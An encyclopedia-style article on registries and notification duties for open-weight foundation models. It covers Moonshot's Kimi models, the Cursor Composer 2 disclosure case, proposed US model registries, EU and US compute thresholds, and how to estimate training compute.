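# Registries and notification duties for publicly released foundation models

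## What it means to register or announce an open-weight model

Registration and notification rules for foundation models place legal duties on those who publish these models for others to download. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as translation and programming. Under a registration rule, the publisher enters the model in an official database, with details of how they trained and tested it. Under a notification rule, the publisher tells a public authority about the model, in some versions before anyone can download it. Neither rule requires the publisher to get permission. Researchers have proposed a national registry for the United States. China already runs a filing system (bei'an) in which companies submit AI services to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

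### Weights, hubs and hosting providers

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) likens them to dials that shape the model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it by changing the numbers. The releaser is the person or organisation that publishes the files containing the weights.

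*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sets out a scale of openness that runs from models a company keeps for its own use, through paid access over the internet, to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to use and modify. Most models that journalists call "open source" are not fully open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that their releasers publish the weights but keep back the data and the training process. Downloaders can test what such a model does, but a registration filing could give them facts they cannot get from the weights: which data went into the model, how much computation the training took, and what the releaser's own safety tests found.

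Most people obtain open-weight models from a model hub, a website that stores models for download. The best known is Hugging Face. It has gained more than 18 million users since 2016, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. People who download a model run it on their own processors or on rented ones in the cloud (Fortune, 2026). Many customers instead pay a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its servers.

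### One model from training to reuse

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, and its short history contains most of what a registry would have to record. In July 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The company then trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro. That makes K3.1 Pro a derivative, the field's term for a model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise altering another.

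Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October through its website and paid API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. Until then, every request passed through Moonshot's own systems, so the company could still have corrected, restricted or switched off the model. It lost that control on 4 November, when the weights were published on Hugging Face.

The hub page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* looks much like a registry entry. It lists the account that uploaded the model, the terms of use, the files and versions, a description written by the releaser (the model card), and a few lines of code for loading the model. Once the model is posted, others decide what happens to it. A company may copy the files to its own machines, or a hosting provider may offer the model to thousands of customers. A developer may train it on medical records or legal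 contracts, compress it to fit smaller hardware, or merge it with another model. Each alteration produces a new set of weights, which its maker can upload under a new name.

A model built on an open-weight model can be released under a name that doesn't mention the original. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a programming model, Composer 2, without saying what it had built the model on. After users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company, it confirmed that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training computation. Cursor did the rest, first training the model on a large body of code and then having it practise programming tasks in a simulated working environment, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to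 Its Agent* describes.

Judging by the parties' statements, nobody had broken Moonshot's terms. Dataconomy quotes Moonshot's account on X as saying that Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting provider Fireworks AI. It also quotes a Cursor co-founder, who called the omission "a miss". Three companies had a part in the product, yet the public learned of its origin only because some users noticed. A rule on derivatives would have to specify which of the three companies must file, and how much a model must be altered to count as new.

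### Why publication cannot be undone

A downloaded model is a complete copy. It works without contacting the releaser, and its owner can duplicate it like any other file. The releaser can delete its own page and the hub can remove the model from its site, but neither step affects the files on other people's disks. Bengio and colleagues state that once weights are available for public download, no one can withdraw all the existing copies.

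Copies of an open-weight model can spread within hours of its release. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Copies can also survive a removal that a hub announces in advance. In 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, said it would ban models that imitate real people, which some users had used to make non-consensual pornography. Users organised to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

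Legal terms, like the technology, often make an open release hard to reverse. Open-source terms typically give users lasting permission to use, modify and pass on what they have downloaded. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) treats this as a benefit because a business can build on open software without fear that the original developer will change its mind. Terms for models vary, and some carry conditions. Moonshot's terms for the earlier Kimi K2, for instance, required very large commercial users to display the model's name. A developer that enforces such a condition against a known company does not thereby retrieve the downloaded files.

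The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the releaser of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. The releaser also cannot recall the model or observe how others use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set open weights apart, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues. Three are attractions: broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to run the model locally. The other two are that nobody can rescind access and nobody can monitor or moderate use.

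The same openness therefore produces both benefits and dangers. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, researchers can examine a model's internals, and developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights and some skill can train that refusal away. Tse and colleagues add that few people need this skill, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.

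Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from the main hubs a significant barrier to casual misuse, since most people will not search far for a copy. For now, the size of the largest models also limits misuse. An ordinary hard drive can hold a 1.56-terabyte model, but running or fine-tuning it takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Removal makes a model harder to find and use, but it does not assure an authority that the model is gone.

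### A ladder of duties

The table lists the duties a legislature can choose from if it wants to know more about open-weight models, from least to most demanding.

| Duty | What the releaser must do | Who learns what | Can anyone say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Publish a document about the model when releasing it | Everyone learns what the document contains, at the moment of release | No |
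| Developer registry | Put its name and contact details on an official list | The authority learns which companies build models, though not necessarily which models | No |
| Model registry | File an entry for each model | The authority learns what the model is and who answers for it; the public does too if the database is open | No |
| Notice to an authority | Report a particular model or release, before or soon after it happens | The authority learns of the event; the public may learn nothing | No |
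| Notice with a waiting period | Report the planned release, then hold the weights back for a fixed time | The authority learns in advance and may have time to test the model | Not under the notice rule itself, though the authority may use other powers in the interval |
| Licence | Apply, and wait for a decision | The authority learns whatever the application requires | Yes |

"Licence" here means official permission to release a model, not the terms of use that a releaser attaches to it. The rungs can overlap, since one law may require both a registry entry and a public report.

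What an authority would know about Moonshot's products depends on whether it registers developers, registers models or requires notice of releases. A developer registry would have one entry for the company. A model registry would have separate entries for Kimi K2.5, K3 and K3.1 Pro, and could record that K3.1 Pro descends from K3. Both registries could be consulted years later, whereas a notice is tied to an event and its value depends on when it arrives. If a country had required thirty days' notice before publication, Moonshot could not have filed on 23 October, the day it announced the model, and still published on 4 November. An authority that received the notice on the day of the upload would have learned of the release at about the same time as everyone else.

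The largest step up in these duties is from giving notice of a release to asking permission for it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, drew a similar line in 2024 when it set out the government's options for powerful open models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists licensing as a restriction, alongside prohibitions, export controls and compulsory staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. A second option is monitoring, in which the government collects information from developers, hubs and independent auditors, and builds up the staff to act on it. The third is to accept or promote openness. Reports, registries and plain notices are forms of monitoring. A waiting period falls between monitoring and restriction because it delays publication without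 giving anyone a veto.

NTIA lists drawbacks of monitoring. Disclosure can burden small companies heavily and expose trade secrets, and a government that collects filings without the expertise to understand them spends money for little benefit. Restricting publication in one country leaves the risks in place if other countries with capable developers do not restrict it too.

A filing requirement is effectively a licence, whatever it is called, if an authority may refuse to accept the filing and publication without an accepted filing is unlawful. A company may also submit to outside scrutiny that no law requires, as Z.AI did with its model GLM-5.3, according to the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it released the weights last. This resembles notice with a waiting period, except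 that the company chose the evaluators and remained free to release the weights regardless of their findings.

Slater argues that duties should match what each actor knows and controls, a test that applies to every level of duty. Rules too often assume instead that one company controls a product's distribution and can govern its later use. By Slater's standard, a duty to report training and test results suits a releaser well, since it has that information before publication, but no releaser of open weights could meet a duty to keep track of every user.

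### Registration without recall

Official registers usually exist so that someone can act on them later. A car register helps a manufacturer find owners when the brakes prove faulty, and a medicines register helps a regulator inspect a product and, if necessary, take it off the market. Inspection is even easier for published weights, because the authority can download the model like anybody else, but recall is not possible. An official who discovers from a registry entry that a model is dangerous may know its name, maker and test results and still have no way to retrieve the copies already downloaded. The entry's usefulness therefore depends on what the authority can do before the weights are public, or on those who can still act afterwards, including model hubs and hosting providers.

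### Why the question is live in 2026

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two groups on a common scale of test scores and counted the days since a public closed model had first reached the level of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first months of 2026. For cyber capabilities, where misuse is a pressing worry, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. These figures exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger. They suggest that if an authority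 is worried by something the best public closed model can do today, it may have half a year or less before anyone can download a model that does the same.

The leaders in both comparisons, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, come from Chinese companies, and Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). A US or EU registration law would therefore have to reach releasers abroad, or work through the hubs and hosting providers that offer their models to local users.

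American politics has made the choice between registration, licensing and bans pressing. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights and asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, denied ever seeking a ban and called for safety tests of all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. A duty to register or give notice would burden releasers less than a ban or a licence, and it would give governments information they otherwise get only when a releaser chooses to publish it.

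## How a national model registry would work

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed an American model registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They objected that policymakers knew only what companies chose to tell them about such models. They wanted governments to open a registry for models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would have to report, in confidence, how large each model is, how and on what data they trained it, and what they know it can do. The law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

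The weights and the training data would stay with the developer. In the United States, the registry could begin in a secure office of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. A developer that filed too little information or lied would face, at a minimum, removal from the registry.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops this sketch into a full design. Hadfield is a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The paper gives the registry four purposes. Officials could track the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. They could identify the models to which a rule applies and the company responsible for each. Lawmakers could write new rules for models with a particular property, such as skill in biology or openly available weights. The registry would also build technical expertise in government, which would need to hire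 and train people who understand the filings. For this reason, the paper recommends that an agency run the registry itself and outsource as little as possible.

Neither text proposes licensing. McKernon and colleagues argue that licensing requires settled safety standards, and that tests of general-purpose models are still too immature to support such standards. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that the filing threshold marks the point at which a government stops understanding what companies are building, regardless of when models become dangerous.

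### When a developer must file

A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, whether through a paid service or a download. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring earlier registration but rejected it for now, because a developer cannot report the final amount of computation or the test results during training, and laboratories build many models that they never release. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights. They set no minimum interval between registration and release, so a developer could register a model the day before releasing it and still comply.

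Developers release many versions of their models, which makes a separate entry for each one impractical. GPT-3 was a set of eight models when OpenAI first described it, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. The design therefore lets a developer group its models into a family and file full details only for the most capable version on each of four measures: number of parameters, training compute, amount of training data, and specific dangerous capabilities. A new version needs a full filing if it exceeds the family's previous maximum by 20% on any of the first three measures, or if it improves markedly on a test of a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer reports only the version's name. After two years, a new version must start a new family, because better training methods can make a model far more capable at the same size.

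To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, the design holds every member to the obligations of the most capable one and requires all members to have the same security measures and degree of openness.

This rule relies heavily on capability tests. For example, if the further training that turned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro added less than a fifth to K3's compute and data, Moonshot would have to report only a new name, unless a test found a large jump in dangerous capabilities. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests of this kind do not yet exist.

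Each developer would confirm or correct its entries twice a year. The designers thought that quarterly reporting, which the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule for in September 2024, would keep laboratories under constant administrative pressure, and that entries updated once a year or less would go stale. Only approved officials could read the filings. The public could only check whether a model's developer had registered it.

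### A specimen entry: Kimi K3

The table fills in the required fields for Kimi K3. The public details come from Moonshot AI's model card and product page, both titled *Kimi K3*, its *Kimi K3 License* (2026), and NVIDIA's model catalogue (2026). "Moonshot to supply" marks facts whose full evidence is in the company's own records, regardless of what it publishes. The example assumes that K3 must be registered. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, well under the design's threshold of one trillion, so a duty to file would have to be based on its training compute, data or dangerous capabilities.

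| Field | What the developer must file | Entry for Kimi K3 | Who knows it, and who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name and form, registration number, address, ordinary and emergency contacts | Moonshot AI, Beijing; Moonshot to supply the rest | Name public; an authority can verify the rest in company records |
| Model and status | Family and version names, date of deployment, whether still on the market | Kimi K3, launched 16 July 2026, available for download | Public; an authority can verify it |
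| Openness | Licence, and public access to weights, training data and code | Weights and code under the Kimi K3 License, which lets users run, fine-tune and modify the model on conditions | Public; an authority can verify it |
| Size | Total parameters, within 10%, and the average number active in use | 2.8 trillion in total, 104 billion active | Public; an authority can count the total from the files |
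| Training compute | All operations used in training, including fine-tuning, within 10% | Moonshot to supply | Developer; an authority can only estimate it |
| Training data | Number of tokens (fragments of text or other data), within 5%, and types of data from a list | Moonshot to supply | Developer; hard to verify |
| Architecture | General type, main innovations, number and kinds of layers, kinds of input | Mixture-of-experts transformer with two attention techniques of Moonshot's own; takes text and images | Public; an authority can verify it from the files |
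| Hardware | Total capacity of the computers used, own premises or cloud, name of any cloud provider | Moonshot to supply | Developer; a cloud provider could confirm part of it |
| Security | Measures that protect weights, training data and code | Moonshot to supply | Developer; an authority would have to inspect |
| Evaluations | Kinds of tests run, methods, scores, results of simulated attacks, risks found | Moonshot to supply the full results | Developer; an authority can run its own tests on the weights |
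| Purpose | Plain description, other known uses, links to documentation | Long programming tasks, knowledge work and reasoning | Public |
| Monitoring | Safety measures tracked after release, and what triggers a response | Moonshot to supply, for its own service | Developer; nobody can monitor the downloaded copies |

In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, which is why K3 has two sizes.

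The compute figure is hard to verify, but officials can check whether it is consistent with the reported parameter and token counts. By a common rule of thumb, initial training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens for K3. If Moonshot reported 30 trillion tokens, an official would expect about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that stage and could ask questions if the filing gave a much lower figure. Officials could catch careless filings this way, but not a developer that understated compute and tokens in the same proportion.

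Some of the fields fit open weights badly. The design has room for only one deployment date, but Moonshot opened its own Kimi K3.1 Pro service before it published the weights, and both dates matter. The possible statuses include "recalled", but published weights can never be recalled. For the openness field, McKernon and colleagues would class a model as open-source if users can get its weights and source code, even if the training data stays secret. Moonshot's licence covers training code as well as the code for running the model, so an official would have to establish which code the company had actually published.

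McKernon and colleagues ask for the amount and types of training data in the registry entry, but at first leave out its sources and copyright status because they expect fierce resistance from laboratories that fear lawsuits. Hadfield's 2026 account of the registry includes the sources. The choice matters for open weights because the files do not show where the data came from.

### Only registered models

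Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover or a fixed daily fine, depending on how serious and frequent the breaches were. McKernon and colleagues treat these fines as a secondary sanction and rely mainly on a duty on the developer's customers.

Suppose a bank wants to use a new model. The registry gives each registered model a unique identifier and its developer a digital certificate, so the bank can look the model up before signing a contract. If the model is large enough to require registration but isn't registered, the bank risks a fine in proportion to its use of the model and, if the bank is a large firm, to its turnover. The bank therefore asks the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model is registered or falls below the threshold. A developer that can't give this guarantee loses the bank and every other law-abiding customer. Because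 buyers do the checking, the state needs few inspectors. Hadfield points out that the rule also affects foreign developers, who must register to enter the market.

Under the same duty, lawful customers would have to stop using a model if the authority suspended its registration. Hadfield describes a case in which the authority could do this after one developer reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. She suggests that software might check a model's status each time a customer sends it a request. The power to suspend makes the registry more like a licence than its proposers' language implies. Developers need no permission to register, but the authority can take away their right to sell. A law granting this power would have to state which risks justify its use.

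For models with open weights, the rule works best against hosting providers. They have addresses and customers, and an official can compare their published catalogues with the registry. For Cursor's programming model, Fireworks AI would have had to check the status of Kimi K2.5 before serving it, and Cursor would have had to do the same before building a product on it. A suspension would have applied to both companies.

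A company that downloads weights and runs them on its own machines is harder to supervise. It has no seller from whom to demand a contractual guarantee, and open-source terms usually disclaim all warranties. Its requests stay inside the company, so no outside system can check them. Hadfield leaves open whether the rule should cover this kind of internal use. She could do so because she took open-weight models to be considerably smaller than GPT-4 and therefore outside the registry's scope. Open-weight models have since grown to the size of Kimi K3, so a legislature would now have to decide whether to cover internal use.

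The rule would be hard to enforce against a private person who has downloaded a model. The 2023 proposal covers individuals as well as companies, but McKernon and colleagues doubt that prosecuting members of the public would be a good use of public money. A suspension would not affect them either. Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to help identify who was scrupulous, because anyone who evaded such a light duty would attract attention. That reasoning works for a developer with a large computing cluster, whose missing entry would be noticed. But someone who only downloads a model has nothing to file, so officials can learn nothing about them from the lack of a filing.

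Releasers also have less reason to register a model they give away. A closed developer that stays off the registry loses paying customers, whereas a foreign releaser of free weights loses users who paid it nothing, plus any revenue from its own paid service in that country. Local businesses that have built on the model are hurt more, because they must stop using it. They cannot file in the releaser's place because they do not know how it trained the model.

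Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) extend registration from models to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Someone harmed by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Under the paper's scheme, a private registry would give each agent an identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals nothing by itself, but the registry can trace it to a responsible person or company. The agent's profile would include a "bill of materials" that names the underlying model. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have known about Kimi from the start. However, the scheme would begin as a voluntary standard, and those who deal with an agent could choose not to check.

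The three also propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on how a model behaves once people use it, including misuse and attempts to defeat its safeguards. These would supply information missing from a registry entry, which is based largely on tests done before release. Whoever releases an open-weight model could report only on its use through their own service.

### How much developers already disclose

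A compulsory registry adds most where developers publish little voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, though the researchers had replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares the five open-weight developers with the eight closed ones and finds that the open group scores higher in every part of the index. The open developers average 50 and the closed ones 35, though scores within the open group are widely split.

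| Open-weight developer | Score | Compute of final training run | Size of training data | Risk tests reported at release | Capability tests others can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 31 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | Yes | No | No |

All five open developers describe their model's architecture in detail, which none of the closed developers does, but anyone who downloads the weights can work out much of it. The open developers whose models are most widely used disclose nothing about compute or risk testing. People can learn little about either from the files, so this is where a registry would add the most information.

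Voluntary disclosure can also lapse. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but left it out in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 over the same year. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, did not reply.

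The index measures what companies tell the public, but companies might tell a government more. Wan and colleagues say companies withhold information about data partly because of copyright lawsuits, and information about compute because of competition. Filing confidentially eases the concern about competitors.

### Objections and replies

McKernon and colleagues acknowledge the main objections, which are that frequent or detailed filings could slow developers down and overwhelm the officials who read them. They try to address both in the design, arguing that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone, that developers mostly report facts they already have, and that grouping models into families and allowing short updates reduces repetition.

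This reply works well for a small team that trains a small model, but less well for a small team that modifies a large one. The compute figure covers initial training as well as fine-tuning, so the maker of a modified K3 would have to include K3's total, which only Moonshot has and which the maker could not look up because Moonshot's entry is confidential. The design also requires every developer to be a legally recognised entity, which an informal group of volunteers on a model hub is not. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would not deter a group with no turnover, so the fixed daily fine would have to be the deterrent. A registry for open weights would need a short form for derivatives, in which the maker names the registered base model and describes only its own changes.

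Larger companies worry about trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would accept a high-level description of the architecture, too general for a rival to copy, and would let only officials see the information. Hadfield compares this with tax, where the state sees commercial details that the public does not. Releasers of open weights have fewer secrets to protect than closed developers because they have already published the model itself. Their remaining secrets are mostly in the data and training methods. But if registry information is confidential, downloaders, hosting providers and outside researchers could learn that a model is registered without learning anything about its safety. Hadfield responds that separate laws can require public reports alongside the registry.

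The registry would attract thieves. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. To limit the damage from a breach, they would leave out data centre addresses, detailed hardware lists and instructions for rebuilding a model. The Carnegie proposal would also leave out the weights. For open-weight models, the most sensitive item left would be the evaluation file, because a report on how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers for as long as copies of that model circulate.

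The last objection is that developers would choose their own tests, run them and report the results, and nobody would check them. McKernon and colleagues accept this because they see no standard tests good enough to impose, and they warn that weak tests can persuade the public that an unsafe model is safe. They would add compulsory tests as the science improves. Until then, an official could at least see which tests a developer had skipped, and a developer that lied would risk a penalty.

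The index shows that outsiders can currently check little. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release what others need to repeat the tests, and only IBM does so for risk tests. None reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, although such overlap can inflate scores. An authority can test open weights itself, but under the Carnegie proposal developers do not hand over the weights when they register, so officials would have to wait until the public release unless a developer volunteered early access.

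## Which models and releasers would have to file

Every filing duty has a trigger, a fact about a model or its releaser that makes the duty apply. Lawmakers have used training compute, company revenue or spending, measured capability, and the act of release, usually in combination. China's filing system adds another trigger, a service's power to influence public opinion.

Training compute is the usual starting point for deciding which models must file, because developers know it early. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate before training begins because they have to reserve the computers. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

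Revenue and spending tests apply to companies rather than models. They exempt small firms and use figures that companies already have in their accounts. They work poorly for open-weight models, because a releaser may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people download.

A capability trigger addresses the danger more directly. In the EU, a model belongs to the strictest class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU presumes this of any model above a compute threshold, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption with test scores and other evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Because the standard rises with the best models, the releaser of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier, might argue that it no longer belongs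 in the class. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its developer's safeguards, which is sensible for open weights because users can remove them.

A capability trigger depends on tests, which McKernon and colleagues thought too immature to carry much legal weight. Some tests are now quite concrete, however. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. An official could repeat such a test on the published weights without knowing how much compute was used to train the model.

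Release is the easiest trigger to observe. EU duties for ordinary models begin when the developer first makes the model available on the EU market, and a free download counts. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, publishing a model's weights would be an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under that bill, a company that first sold access to a large model and published the weights twelve days later, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro, could face new duties when it published the weights.

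### The thresholds, and how they have moved

The table sets out the lines in the EU rules, three state laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Main duties, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP, if the model produces language, or images or video from text | None | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
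| EU: model with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, security |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Transparency report, incident reports |
| The same state laws: large frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Public safety framework; in New York and Illinois, also ownership details for a state agency |
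| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Transparency report, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Public safety framework, yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion, both over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

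Each tier of the FRONTIER Act carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Most of these duties involve publishing something. Among the enacted rules in the table, only the EU rules require developers to notify an authority that a particular model exists, and only above the higher threshold. The New York and Illinois filings cover the company rather than individual models, so they amount to a developer registry.

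The lower EU threshold is only a guide. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the rules if it can do nothing else, while the rules do cover a model below the threshold if it is unusually versatile. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and were not typical of the models the law should cover.

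The American federal proposal changed more. Its forerunner, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that only companies with more than $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have been exempt even if it had trained the most powerful model in the world. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill closed this gap by removing the revenue floor from the lowest tier.

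The tiers still leave a gap because the two upper ones require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spends $10 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier and does not have to publish a safety framework. The same is true of a releaser that gives its weights away and earns $40 million in three years, however many people use the model.

A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the July text as the latest version. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* discussed a revision that Trahan had proposed by early December, so the July figures may not be final.

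The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to account for more efficient training methods. If better methods made a dangerous model possible at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the department could not lower the threshold to cover it. The European Commission can adjust its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and add other measures of capability.

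### Estimating the compute

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Researchers usually write this as C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes two of the six operations, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

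DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is 33 times the lower EU threshold, a third of the higher one and about 3% of the American one. In this estimate, N counts only the parameters active for each token. Mistakenly using the model's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the higher EU threshold.

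Kimi K3's parameter count is public but its token count is not, so the formula has to be solved for the number of tokens that would reach each threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would cross 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 160 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. At the same ratio, K3 would have been trained on about 42 trillion tokens, using 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above both EU thresholds and about a quarter of the American one.

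K3 would have needed nearly four times that ratio to reach the American threshold on initial training alone. A ratio that high can't be ruled out, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Moonshot very probably has to file a notice for K3 in Europe, but only Moonshot can settle whether K3 would count as a frontier model in the United States.

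The formula also leaves out some of the compute used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating those attempts takes about two operations per active parameter per token before any learning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, and the compute used to generate it appears in neither N nor D. These omissions can be large. The Kimi base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute for Cursor's Composer 2, so an estimate of the base model's compute would miss the other three quarters.

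EU developers may use any method that is accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report, according to Mayer Brown (2025). They can calculate from the model's architecture, as above, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, their running time and the speed they achieved. The margin matters near a threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used just over 10²⁵.

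### Counting compute in derivatives

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the main training run, including further training, as part of the same model's lifecycle. K3.1 Pro would therefore count as a later stage of K3, and Moonshot would update its existing documentation.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only their own changes and new training data, which is close to the short form that a model registry would need for derivatives.

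Under the EU rule, a modifier counts as the developer of a new model if its own training uses about a third as much compute as the original model's. Few modifiers will reach that threshold, but Cursor evidently did, so it would count as a developer. If the base model accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold.

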